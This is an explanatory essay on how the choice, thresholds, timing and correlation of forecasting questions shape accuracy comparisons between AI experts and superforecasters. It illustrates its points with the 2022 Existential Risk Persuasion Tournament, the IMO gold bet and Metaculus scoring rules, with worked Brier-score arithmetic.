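# How the choice of questions affects forecasting comparisons between AI experts and generalists

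## What is compared, and how a question set comes about

Forecasting studies of artificial intelligence often compare AI experts, who know the field professionally, with generalists, who have shown skill at forecasting but usually do not work on AI. Researchers ask both groups the same questions about the future and, once the outcomes are known, check whose probabilities were closer. The result depends on which questions the researchers picked, and it matters to anyone who has to decide whose expectations to plan around, since the groups often disagree about how quickly AI will advance.

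The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 is a good example. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs studies of forecasting, put 172 questions to 169 experts and proven generalists, on subjects that included AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, meaning that events had settled them under criteria fixed in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found overall parity between the groups. Yet on four AI results the experts had given what actually happened an average probability of 24.6%, and the generalists only 9.7%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

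These findings don't contradict each other, because the 38 questions covered bioweapons and renewable energy as well as AI, while the four covered only AI. But someone who wants to know which group forecasts AI better has two figures to choose from, and each comes from a set of questions that might have been chosen differently.

### The two groups

Most of these studies recruit their generalists from superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) defines superforecasters as people who finished in the top 2% for accuracy in at least one year of the Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) tournament, which a US intelligence research agency funded, or who did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public site for geopolitical forecasting. Most of them qualified through ACE. The label therefore shows accuracy on a particular set of questions, which Hadshar,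 in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, describes as mainly short-range geopolitics and economics. Hadshar sees limited evidence that the skill carries over to technical subjects such as AI.

"Expert" is a looser term. In the 2022 tournament, the "domain experts" on an AI question were AI specialists, while "all experts" also included people who study nuclear weapons, biological risk or existential risk in general. Only nine AI specialists forecast the date of advanced AI, compared with more than thirty superforecasters, and only five answered a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people in all areas.

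Murphy and colleagues run a larger panel, which has answered monthly surveys since June 2025. It has 60 superforecasters and 339 experts, of whom 76 are computer scientists, 76 work in the AI industry, 68 are economists and 119 are policy specialists. Their definition of an expert is broad enough to include economists forecasting results on a mathematics test for AI systems and computer scientists forecasting employment. Murphy and colleagues find only small differences between the forecasts of these subgroups, so the breadth of the definition may matter less than one would guess. Still, the kinds of people counted as experts differ from study to study.

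### From a topic to a score

AI and mathematics are a convenient example because many people wrote questions about the same event. In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who disagreed about how smoothly AI would advance, looked for a question on which their predictions would differ. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records the one they chose: whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the probability below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%.

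The medal question left out much of the dispute. Christiano had also offered a bet on four consecutive years of economic growth above 10% before 2045, but he saw that Yudkowsky could hardly collect before 2045 unless the world ended. The two also looked for events that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, but found no clear disagreement that would be resolved in time. Growth and catastrophe were presumably closer to the centre of their argument than a school contest was, but the contest had a set date.

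Other topics drop out because nobody can measure them. The *Question writing and submission guidelines* of Metaculus, a large public forecasting site, include a "clairvoyance test". A question passes if someone who saw the future could say definitely whether the event had happened. One of the site's examples of a question that does poorly on this test is "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" The guidelines recommend replacing such a question with several measurable ones. The organisers of the 2022 tournament similarly defined "advanced AI" as a single system that could meet four criteria, including passing a two-hour adversarial Turing test and learning the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. For AGI, they asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that it exists.

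The choice of stand-in can change how far apart the groups appear. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a 13% chance and AI experts gave it 20%. The survey defined AGI, roughly, as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or transform the economy as deeply. For "transformative AI" by 2070, defined as world output growing by more than 15% in a year, superforecasters gave 3.8% and experts 15%. The expert figure was therefore about one and a half times the superforecasters' under one definition and about four times under the other, and Hadshar gives no sign that different people answered the two questions. The survey included only 23 experts and did not reward accuracy, so the exact ratios deserve little weight.

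A question set can also leave out a measurable topic. The tournament's organisers left catastrophic risk from pathogens out of the main event because their funders worried about spreading dangerous information, as Hadshar explains in a companion post on AI risk.

The next choice is the threshold. Christiano considered asking whether an AI would solve the contest's hardest problem rather than win gold, and gave that less than 4%. He guessed perhaps 20% for a bronze or silver. Each was a defensible way to ask about AI and mathematics. Commenters objected that gold could be too easy to win. One argued that in the 2015 contest, a program built for certain mechanical kinds of problem might have scored enough on the five easiest problems without coming close to solving the sixth. A similar worry arose when AI systems reached gold standard in July 2025. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the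 IMO* points out that the one hard problem that year was exceptionally hard, while AI systems could already solve problems like the rest. The gold result therefore placed their ability somewhere in the wide gap between "medium" and "brutal", but a forecaster who had expected gold still earned full credit.

A question's deadline determines whether its forecasts can be scored within a useful time. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) begin with the problem that long-term debates tend to stall because people lack reliable ways to weigh rival claims. Organisers respond by adding questions with near dates. In the 2022 tournament, they rewarded forecasts for years after 2030 by a substitute method, in which participants also predicted one another's answers. This method determines rewards but doesn't show who was right. The experts' median probability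 that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. That disagreement is large enough to be well worth scoring, but no accuracy comparison can include it for decades.

Then somebody has to write the conditions and name a source that will settle the matter. Small differences here sent the Olympiad questions in opposite directions:

- On Manifold, a market site that uses play money, *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad by the end of 2025?* resolved "yes" for mathematics.
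- *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal on it?* (2025), also on Manifold, resolved "no". Its condition was that some outsiders could run the system themselves.
- Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal in the International Math Olympiad?* (2021) remained open after the July results, with an estimate of August 2026.
- Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* shows a betting contract that relied on two outside prize schemes as its source. In the last trades listed, "yes" sold for a tenth of a cent on the dollar.

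*I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* used Metaculus's conditions but dropped the open-source requirement, so a closed system would also count. Someone who had forecast 90% would score very well on one of these versions and poorly on another, even though their view of AI and the event itself were the same.

Convenience also matters at this stage. Metaculus prefers figures that a reliable source publishes regularly. Its policy is to reject any question that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless the question seems important enough to justify the work.

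Researchers may adjust forecasts after collecting them. Murphy and colleagues raised any forecast below 19% for the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, because a model had already reached that level. Such corrections affected fewer than 1% of forecasts. Missing forecasts may matter more, because some panel members skip questions on which they hold inside information. The expert group's score on those questions then leaves out the experts who probably know most about the answer.

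A question can still be dropped at resolution, after everyone has answered it. Murphy and colleagues dropped one about the use of AI in school lessons because forecasters had read it in opposite ways. They resolve the other questions with reputable data where they can. Where no such data exist, they plan to have the panel that made the forecasts also estimate the true value on the resolution date.

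What remains is arithmetic. For a yes-or-no question the usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. In the 2022 tournament the experts had given 8.6% to an AI gold at the Olympiad by the time it happened, and the superforecasters 2.3%. If we treat each figure as one forecast on a yes-or-no question, the scores are

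experts: (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.835

superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.955

Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so both groups did badly here, though the experts did somewhat less badly. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes an event has probability p and reports q expects a score of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is lowest, and therefore best, when q equals p.

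### What the questions are a sample of

The questions that remain form the question set, and researchers average the scores over it. The average exactly describes performance on those questions, but people usually want to draw a wider conclusion, such as "experts are better at forecasting AI". They are then treating the question set as a sample, so they need to state which population of questions they mean. It could be questions about every published test of AI systems over the next three years, or about everything a finance ministry would like to know about AI before it writes a budget. Experts might well be ahead in one of these populations and behind in the other.

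Researchers already think this way about people. Murphy and colleagues define which experts they want to represent, compile lists of them, and reweight the answers of those who took part to match the lists on age, experience, education and other traits. For questions, they give five categories (inputs to AI, capabilities, adoption, impacts and broad scenarios) and a list of sources of ideas, which is more than many studies offer. But the categories don't determine how much each should count, and averaging over all the questions weights each category by the number of questions in it.

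The number of questions can also overstate how much evidence a sample provides. Three of the four AI results from 2022 were scores of large language models on standard tests, and faster general progress in such models would raise all three together. They therefore provide less information than three unrelated events would.

### Difficulty and advantage

Hard questions or unusual events that year do not usually make a question set unfair for comparing groups. Suppose that both groups give 10% to something that then happens. Each scores 0.81, a very poor score, and the gap between them is zero. Twenty more questions like it would worsen both groups' averages and shrink the average gap, but they could not change which group was ahead.

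A question affects the ranking only if one group forecasts it more accurately than the other. In the 2022 tournament, both groups did badly on the Olympiad question, but the experts were less wrong. Both also expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did. The superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram, which was closer to the actual figure of $7.50 than the experts' $3.50.

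This gives a fairly exact meaning to selection bias in a comparison. For each question in the population, take the superforecasters' Brier score minus the experts', so that a positive gap favours the experts. On the Olympiad question it is about 0.12. The quantity of interest is the average gap over the whole population, and the study observes the average over the chosen set. For a set of fixed size, the expected difference between these averages is

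(covariance between a question's chance of selection and its gap) ÷ (average chance of selection)

A study will tend to overstate the experts' advantage if the questions more likely to be included are also the ones that favour experts. If selection is unrelated to the gap between experts and generalists, the expected error is zero, no matter how hard the questions are or how odd the selection rule looks. Metaculus's 15-minute rule, for instance, surely changes which questions exist, but it biases a comparison only if the questions that take longer to resolve would have favoured one group more than the quick ones do.

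The cancellation described above assumes that both groups answer the same questions. If experts answer only the AI questions and superforecasters answer everything, and the AI questions happen to be hard, the experts' raw average will look worse for reasons unrelated to their skill. Murphy and colleagues normalise scores across questions when they calculate prizes, partly for this reason. Subtracting the average score on each question removes the difficulty that everyone shared. Dividing by the spread of scores, another common step, gives more weight to questions on which forecasters differed little, which can change the ranking just as changing the questions can. Neither step removes the advantage one side has on questions that suit it.

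## How the question mix can decide the winner

Suppose every question in a set asks whether something will change by a certain date, such as whether a record will be broken, and that the generalists give each change a 10% probability while the experts give each one 30%. These numbers are invented, but the experts in the 2022 tournament also gave the higher probability to an AI winning gold at the Olympiad.

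If things stay as they are, the generalists score 0.10² = 0.01 and the experts 0.30² = 0.09, so the generalists do better by 0.08. If the change happens, the generalists score 0.90² = 0.81 and the experts 0.70² = 0.49, so the experts do better by 0.32. The experts' lead when a change happens is four times the generalists' lead when it doesn't, so the groups tie when one question in five resolves as a change. With the same forecasts on ten questions, the generalists would lead by an average of 0.04 if one change happened, and the experts would lead by an average of 0.04 if three did.

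### The break-even share

The tie at one in five follows from a short piece of algebra. Let a be the generalists' probability of change and b the experts' higher one, and let X be 1 if the change happens and 0 if it doesn't. The gap on one question, with a positive number again favouring the experts, is

(a − X)² − (b − X)² = (b − a)(2X − a − b)

MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, uses this identity to compare players in a university department's football forecasting contest. If the groups give the same two probabilities to every question, averaging over the set replaces X with s, the share of questions that resolve as change:

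average gap = (b − a)(2s − a − b)

This is zero when s = (a + b)/2, so with 10% and 30% the break-even share is 20%. Under the logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, the break-even share would be about 19%.

The break-even share lies halfway between the two forecasts, so the winner is whichever group gave a probability closer to the share of changes in the set. This comparison would be fair if changes were as common in the set as in the population of questions that people care about. If only 15% of the questions in that population resolve as change, the generalists are the better forecasters, by an average of 0.02. But organisers who prefer eventful subjects might choose a set in which 25% of questions resolve as change, and they would report that the experts were ahead by 0.02.

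Organisers can't correct this by balancing the number of "yes" and "no" answers. If they changed "Will the record fall?" to "Will the record stand?" on half of their questions, both groups would report the opposite probabilities and get the same scores, because, as MacKay notes, the Brier score treats the two answers symmetrically.

Real forecasters give different probabilities to different questions, so the overall gap is the average of (b − a)(2X − a − b), using each question's own a and b. Questions on which the groups agree add nothing to the gap, because b − a is zero. If the groups differed much on only ten of a hundred questions, the share of changes among those ten would largely determine the result.

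### Choosing questions by their outcome

The share of changes can reach 100% if someone chooses the questions after seeing what happened, even with no intention to mislead. In a 2024 account of how it compares forecasting bots with people, Metaculus describes an imaginary ten-year tournament of 100 questions. Each asks whether an event with a 20% chance of happening will happen before the tournament ends. On average, two questions resolve in the first year, and both must resolve "yes" because no question can resolve "no" before the deadline.

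On those two questions, someone who gave every event a 50% chance has a Brier score of 0.25, and someone who correctly gave each a 20% chance has 0.64. If 20 of the 100 events have happened by the end, the forecaster who said 20% averages 0.16 and the other still averages 0.25. Metaculus avoided this problem in its analysis by excluding questions that resolved early.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) showed by simulation that this kind of selection can make a deliberately biased forecaster look better than an ideal one. The simulation generated 10,000 outcomes and compared an ideal forecaster, who made the best possible use of the available information, with an "extremist", who added a constant 2.5 to the same forecasts. Over all the outcomes, the ideal forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. Over only the largest 5% or so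 of outcomes, the ideal forecaster's error was 2.12 and the extremist's was 1.61.

After a crisis, people often judge forecasters by whether they predicted it. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) points to recent comparisons of weather models that score only the forecasts issued when an extreme event occurred. Testing experts against generalists only on AI milestones that some system has since reached would have the same defect. It would favour the group that gave higher probabilities, even if that group had also expected a dozen other milestones that no system reached. Lerch and colleagues explain that sorting cases by what forecasters predicted, rather than by what happened, avoids this distortion.

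### Several types of question in one set

Most question sets cover more than one type of question, and a group may lead on one type and trail on another. The overall gap is then a weighted sum:

overall gap = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + …

Here each w is a type's share of the questions and each g is the average gap on that type. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the experts lead by 0.06 on benchmark questions, which ask about AI systems' scores on standard tests, and that the generalists lead by 0.02 on adoption questions, which ask how widely people and firms use AI. If w is the share of benchmark questions, then

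overall gap = 0.06w − 0.02(1 − w) = 0.08w − 0.02

The groups tie when benchmark questions make up 25% of the set. The experts' lead on benchmark questions is three times the generalists' lead on adoption questions, so it takes three adoption questions to offset one benchmark question. The experts win by 0.02 if benchmark questions make up 50% of the set, and the generalists win by 0.012 if they make up 10%.

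The size of a lead depends on the questions as well as on skill, because some questions leave more room for improvement than others. A forecaster who gives every event its correct base rate, p, can expect a Brier score of p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for events that happen half the time and 0.0475 for events that happen 5% of the time. Even perfect foresight about the rarer events would therefore improve on that score by only 0.0475 per question on average.

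*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary set of 50 "coin-flip" questions and 50 questions about rare events. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but knows only the base rate for the coin flips, and scores 0.125 overall. Another knows only the base rate for rare events but improves the coin-flip score from 0.25 to 0.15, and scores about 0.1 overall, which is better. Paleka and colleagues conclude that no amount of skill with very rare events can make up for weakness on the coin flips. That is true of an even mix, but the weighted sum shows that the forecaster who predicts rare events perfectly wins once they make up more than about 68% of the set.

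Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, had seven language models forecast 40 questions from a prediction market. Differences between questions accounted for 85.2% of the variation in Brier scores, and differences between models for 0.5%. Much of the 85.2% is presumably difficulty that all seven models shared, which doesn't affect their order, so the figure doesn't measure how far the question mix could change a ranking.

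A ranking can change with the mix of questions if one model does well on questions where another does badly. In this analysis, the remaining 14% of the variation includes this effect and random noise. That 14% is many times larger than the 0.5% for consistent differences between models, so the mix could affect the ranking considerably. Jenkins and Cardei warn that seven models are too few to estimate the models' share of the variation well, and they recommend reporting scores by type of question.

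### When the better forecaster wins on any mix

Changing the question mix can't reverse the result if one group is at least as accurate as the other on every type of question, because every g in the weighted sum then has the same sign or is zero. If the experts led by 0.06 on benchmark questions and by 0.01 on adoption questions, changing the mix could shrink their lead to 0.01 but couldn't make the generalists win.

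MacKay describes an imaginary forecaster, the "savant", who knows the true probability of every event. Anyone who reports q when the true probability is p has an expected score worse than the savant's by (q − p)². The savant therefore has the best expected score on any set of questions, as long as nobody chose them based on their outcomes.

Even the savant can lose by chance. In MacKay's example, each event has a true probability of 50%, and a rival's forecasts are always off by 10 percentage points. The rival still has about a 16% chance of beating the savant over 100 questions, and about a 2% chance over 400.

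The objection fails when each group knows something the other doesn't. An AI researcher may know that a laboratory is close to a result, while an experienced generalist may have a better idea of how long firms take to change the way they work. Each group could then be ahead on the questions that draw on its knowledge, and which group forecasts better overall would depend on how much each type of question counts.

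Even a lead on every broad type of question doesn't guarantee that a group would stay ahead if the mix changed. Experts might lead on AI capabilities overall because they do very well on mathematics and coding, while doing worse than generalists on robotics. With more robotics questions, generalists could come out ahead in that category. The lead is guaranteed to hold only if the group is ahead on every subject whose share might differ between the study and the situation where someone wants to apply it.

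The exact weights don't always matter, though. In the invented example, anyone who cares about benchmarks at least as much as adoption gets the same winner, because the ranking changes only when benchmarks get less than 25% of the weight. A finance ministry that cares almost entirely about adoption gets a different one. If a study reports the gap between the two groups for each question type, readers can calculate the break-even share and see whether their priorities fall above or below it.

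### Where the threshold falls

Organisers often turn a quantity into a yes-or-no question by choosing a threshold. For its 2024 bot tournament, Metaculus replaced questions such as "What will US GDP be?" with questions about whether the figure would exceed 2% or 4%. If the figure were 3%, the answer would be "yes" for the 2% threshold and "no" for the 4% threshold.

The choice of threshold can change the share of questions that resolve "yes" even when the topic stays the same. For example, the best final scores on twenty tests of AI systems might be spread evenly between 40 and 80 points. About three-quarters of the questions would resolve "yes" if the organisers asked whether each score would pass 50, but only about a quarter would if they asked about 70.

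Forecasters will also give lower probabilities to the higher threshold, so a smaller share of "yes" outcomes doesn't automatically favour the more cautious group. The winner depends on where the threshold falls relative to both the forecasts and the result. In a hypothetical example, the generalists expect a score of about 50 on a test, the experts expect about 70, and the actual score is 60. Both groups express their uncertainty as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points.

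| Question: will the score exceed... | Generalists' probability | Experts' probability | Outcome | Who does better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30? | 98% | almost 100% | yes | almost no difference |
| 55? | 31% | 93% | yes | experts, by 0.47 |
| 65? | 7% | 69% | no | generalists, by 0.47 |
| 90? | almost 0% | 2% | no | almost no difference |

The result is equally far from both groups' central forecasts, so neither group understood the test better. But the experts win easily when the question uses a threshold of 55, and the generalists win by the same margin when it uses 65. Questions with thresholds of 30 and 90 barely affect the comparison because both groups give nearly the same answers to them.

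One way to avoid choosing a threshold is to ask for a whole probability distribution and score it with the continuous ranked probability score, which Lerch and colleagues describe as the Brier score added up over every possible threshold. In the example, this score gives an exact tie. But many questions use a single threshold, as the Olympiad bet did.

Asking a question at several thresholds makes the result depend less on any one of them. But the same number then resolves every version of the question, so the versions aren't independent.

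### Questions that resolve together

Metaculus once asked which of 15 countries would confirm infections with a new strain of mpox before a certain date. If the strain spread widely, many of the answers would be "yes", and if it didn't, most would be "no". The 15 answers therefore provide more evidence about forecasting skill than one answer would, but less than 15 independent answers would.

Survey researchers have a standard approximation for this problem. When a group contains n observations and the correlation between any two of them is r, the effective number of independent observations is

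n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Four questions with an invented correlation of 0.8 carry as much information as 4 ÷ 3.4, or about 1.2, independent questions. Adding more questions of the same kind soon stops helping, since even a thousand carry only as much information as about 1.25 independent ones. If the correlation is 1, the group counts as a single observation however many questions it contains, as PlasmoGenEpi's *The Design Effect* explains for surveys that take several observations at each site.

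In a comparison of two groups, r is the correlation between the gaps on different questions. If one group has consistently expected more progress than the other, outcomes that move together usually produce correlated gaps. Paleka and colleagues give the example of someone forecasting many questions in September 2024 about American politics in 2025. The presidential election would influence many of the answers, so a forecaster who assumed the right winner would do well on all of them.

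The general pace of AI progress could have the same effect. If the experts expect faster progress than the generalists in every area, an unexpectedly fast year will favour them on many questions at once. The questions then mostly test a single belief about speed. The problem would be smaller if the experts expected faster progress than the generalists in mathematics but slower progress in robotics, because a fast year would help them on one subject and hurt them on the other.

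Metaculus deals with the problem by giving related questions less weight. In a group of N logically related questions, such as several thresholds for one quantity, each question gets a weight of log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1). Three related questions together count as 1.5, and 64 questions about which team will win a basketball championship count as about six. Under the survey formula, these totals imply a correlation of 0.5 for the group of three but only about 0.16 for the group of 64. Metaculus acknowledges that reasonable people may disagree about the weights.

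The weights can change a ranking considerably. When Metaculus applied them to its bots, one bot rose from 13th to 6th, partly because three bad forecasts about geomagnetic storms now counted as 1.5 questions. Another fell from 18th to 36th, even though it had forecast more than 100 questions. Metaculus sees such large moves as a sign that much of the original ranking was noise. Because the weights can affect results this much, it matters whether the organisers fixed them before they saw the outcomes.

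### Counting questions as well as people

A study might report a narrow margin of error because hundreds of people took part, even though they answered only a few questions. That margin shows how much the result might change with different people, but not with different questions.

Language researchers have also faced this problem. An experimenter might show that people recognise a set of nouns faster than a set of verbs, but the difference could come from the particular words chosen. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) credit Clark with showing in 1973 how to test whether a result extends to words and people beyond those in the experiment.

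Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, address the same issue in experiments that use materials such as photographs of faces. They show that an analysis can be substantially biased if it treats only the people, or only the materials, as a sample. They propose a statistical model that includes both sources of variation.

For forecasting, a rough version of the idea is

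variance of the average gap ≈ (variance between questions ÷ number of questions) + (variance between people ÷ number of people)

A full model would also allow for particular people doing unusually well on particular questions. Recruiting more people reduces only the error that comes from sampling people. In the invented example with forecasts of 10% and 30%, each question favours either the generalists by 0.08 or the experts by 0.32. If changes happen 20% of the time, this gap has a standard deviation of 0.16. With 16 independent questions, the standard error from the questions alone is 0.04, whether the study has fifty participants or five thousand.

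*Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, a paper on brain-scanning studies, says that most researchers would doubt a study that compared five very different people in one condition with five very different people in another, but many accept an equally small number of pictures or words. Murphy and colleagues' large panel greatly reduces the uncertainty about people, but a result that rested on a handful of its questions would still be uncertain.

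MacKay offers a rule of thumb for two forecasters whose probabilities typically differ by 0.1. Over 100 questions, their average Brier scores should differ by more than 0.02 before anyone rejects luck as the explanation. Over the 38 resolved questions from the 2022 tournament, the difference would have to be just over 0.03. The rule assumes the questions are independent, so correlated questions require a larger difference.

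Researchers can also estimate the uncertainty from the questions themselves. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares pairs of AI models on the questions that both answered. It then draws 10,000 new sets of the same size from those questions, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference between the models each time. The middle 95% of these differences form the uncertainty interval. This method works poorly for very small sets. Metaculus points out that a forecaster with only five scores, all positive, will come out ahead in every resampled set.

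Related questions should stay together in such a calculation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes a similar correction for tests of language models, where several questions may refer to the same passage. The correction treats a cluster of related questions as one observation if their scores are perfectly correlated, and leaves the ordinary margin of error unchanged if the scores are unrelated.

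These methods measure the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of questions, assuming the questions are a fair sample of the population. They can't detect bias in how the organisers chose the questions. If no question in the original set is about adoption, none of the 10,000 resampled sets will include one. The interval may be narrow and still exclude the result that a balanced set would have given.

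## Near-term questions and the advantage of predicting no change

A tournament can score only questions that have resolved, and those with near dates usually resolve first. Most things change little in two or three years, so people who expect little change may score better early on. On AI, those people are usually the superforecasters, which is the main reason to suspect that near-term questions favour generalists. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 allows a partial check, because it asked both experts and superforecasters near-term questions on AI and several other subjects.

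### The tournament and its first scores

Between June and October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats to humanity, some only a couple of years away and others as distant as 2100. They worked first alone, then in separate groups of superforecasters and experts, and finally in mixed groups, where the two kinds of forecaster could argue before forecasting again. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes these stages and reports that the accuracy prizes depended on questions about 2024 and 2030. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the experts were more pessimistic, especially about long-run threats from AI, and that neither group persuaded the other much in four months.

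The Forecasting Research Institute wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether accuracy on near-term questions correlated with particular beliefs about long-term risk. Neither aim required the near-term questions to be representative of AI or any other subject.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* counts 59 questions in the tournament, while the institute counts 172, presumably because many questions asked about several dates. The question about the cost of hydrogen from renewable electricity, for example, has resolved for 2024 and will resolve again for 2030. Many of the 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025 are probably the earliest-dated versions of questions that will resolve again later, so the 38 are not a random fifth of the tournament.

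On those 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. If the scores follow a bell curve, that is about the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles. Educated members of the public did much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or about the 3rd percentile. The questions were evidently hard enough to separate practised or knowledgeable forecasters from other people, but not superforecasters from experts.

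This comparison pools the results of experts forecasting in their own fields, such as AI specialists on AI and nuclear specialists on nuclear weapons. If experts did better than generalists in one field and worse in another, the differences could cancel out and make the two groups look equally accurate.

### Losing to a forecast of no change

The institute also scored two mechanical forecasts, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Individual participants failed to beat either. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the largest gap between the groups. But there was only weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change forecast, and they did not beat the trend forecast.

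Well-informed people can lose to a rule that uses no judgement. On a question about whether an event will happen, the no-change forecast is 0%. By the break-even formula, someone who gives every event a 15% chance beats that forecast only if more than 7.5% of the events happen. If 5% happen, the no-change forecast scores 0.05 and the 15% forecast scores 0.0575. Even giving every event the correct 5% chance improves the score only to 0.0475. To do much better than the no-change forecast, a forecaster has to know which events are more likely than others.

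On a question about a quantity, the no-change forecast repeats the latest value. This can be a strong forecast, as it was for the amount of carbon dioxide that machines capture directly from the air. In 2024 they captured 0.01 million tonnes a year, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. Unless capture had fallen since 2022, the no-change forecast was between zero and 0.01 million, so it missed by at most 0.01 million.

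The institute says the two algorithms did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving variables or unlikely events that then didn't happen. This seems right, and it also helps interpret the small gap between the groups. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a review by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, notes that most past long-range forecasting exercises can't be compared with a baseline, which makes it hard to tell how difficult the questions were. Here the baseline shows that forecasters had few chances to improve their scores by predicting change.

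AI experts and generalists both did worse than the no-change forecast, so its success doesn't show which group benefited from the choice of questions. That depends on which group's forecasts were closer to it, and how often.

### AI moved faster than expected and climate technology moved slower

On AI, the superforecasters' predictions were closer to no change, which made them less accurate. The table gives the probabilities the two groups assigned to four results. MATH is a test of competition mathematics, MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

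| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each result a probability two to four times as high as the superforecasters did. For the first three tests, the figures are presumably the chance of a score at least as high as the one AI systems reached, since the chance of any exact score would be tiny. If so, both groups' middle estimates were too low on all three.

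These percentages probably make the experts look better than a full score would. They use the actual result as the threshold, so the answer is always "yes" and the higher probability scores better. A full score would cover every threshold, including those just above the result, where the answer is "no" and the superforecasters' lower probabilities would have scored better. The experts would probably still come out ahead, because the results were less extreme relative to their forecasts than to the superforecasters', but some of that could reflect greater uncertainty rather than a better central estimate.

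The four results may also not be typical of the tournament's AI questions. The institute says the resolved set included "AI benchmarks and other AI progress indicators", and it lists these four under a heading about participants underestimating AI progress. If other indicators moved more slowly, leaving them out would favour the group that expected more progress. The averages of 24.6% and 9.7% are therefore good evidence that the experts were less surprised by these four results, but they don't measure how well either group forecasts AI overall.

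On climate technology, by contrast, both groups were too optimistic, and the experts were more so than the superforecasters. The superforecasters' median forecast for hydrogen was $3 a kilogram too low, and the experts' was $4 too low. For carbon capture, the superforecasters expected 32 times the actual amount and the experts 60 times.

In both fields, the specialists expected more progress than the superforecasters. They were the more accurate group on AI, where progress was fast, but the less accurate one on the two climate technologies, where it was slow. This makes it harder to attribute their accuracy on AI entirely to expertise. People who work on a technology may tend to expect more of it, either because they know more or because optimists are more likely to enter the field. Whatever the cause, forecasters with that tendency would do better on questions about technologies that happened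 to advance quickly.

A rough calculation shows how the experts could do so much better on AI and still only tie overall. If we treat each row of the table as a yes-or-no forecast, the experts' average Brier score is better by about 0.235. If all four results were among the 38 and the institute had used plain Brier scores, the superforecasters would have needed an average lead of about 0.028 on the other 34 questions for an exact tie. That is the difference in score between forecasts of 17% and 3% for an event that doesn't happen. The institute reports its results in standard deviations, so these numbers give only a sense of scale.

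The superforecasters could thus have balanced a few large losses on AI with many small gains from predicting no change on questions where little happened. But the same total could have come from a few large expert errors on climate technology, with hardly any difference between the groups on the remaining questions.

### Questions that settle early in only one direction

Scoring forecasts early can also favour people who expect fast change, as in Metaculus's hypothetical tournament, where questions could resolve before the deadline only as "yes". Questions such as "In what year will this happen?" can have the same effect. Someone who was sure the event would happen in 2024 loses no points until it happens, even after 2024 has passed.

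Suppose a tournament asks when each of ten AI milestones will be reached. For each, the generalists give a 5% chance that it will happen within three years, and the experts give 15%. After three years, one milestone has been reached. If the organisers score only that one, using the three-year probabilities, the generalists get 0.9025 and the experts 0.7225, so the experts lead by 0.18. The generalists would have led by 0.02 on each of the other nine, which also adds up to 0.18, so the two groups would tie if the organisers scored all ten.

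The organisers can avoid the problem by turning every "when" question into a question about the same date, such as "by the end of 2025?", and scoring all the milestones, including those nobody has reached. Forecasters who gave a full range of years have already supplied the necessary probabilities.

The Olympiad question appears to have entered the 2025 results because it was settled early. The institute presents it as a forecast of the year in which an AI would win gold, so it would have stayed open without the gold-standard result of July 2025. The institute discusses that result alongside the three test scores, which suggests that the question was one of the 38, although its summary doesn't say so. The tournament also asked for the date of the first publicly known "advanced AI". In 2025 the institute still expected to follow up on that question in 2030. A participant who had expected advanced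 AI by 2024 would therefore not have been penalized for the mistake in the first round of scores.

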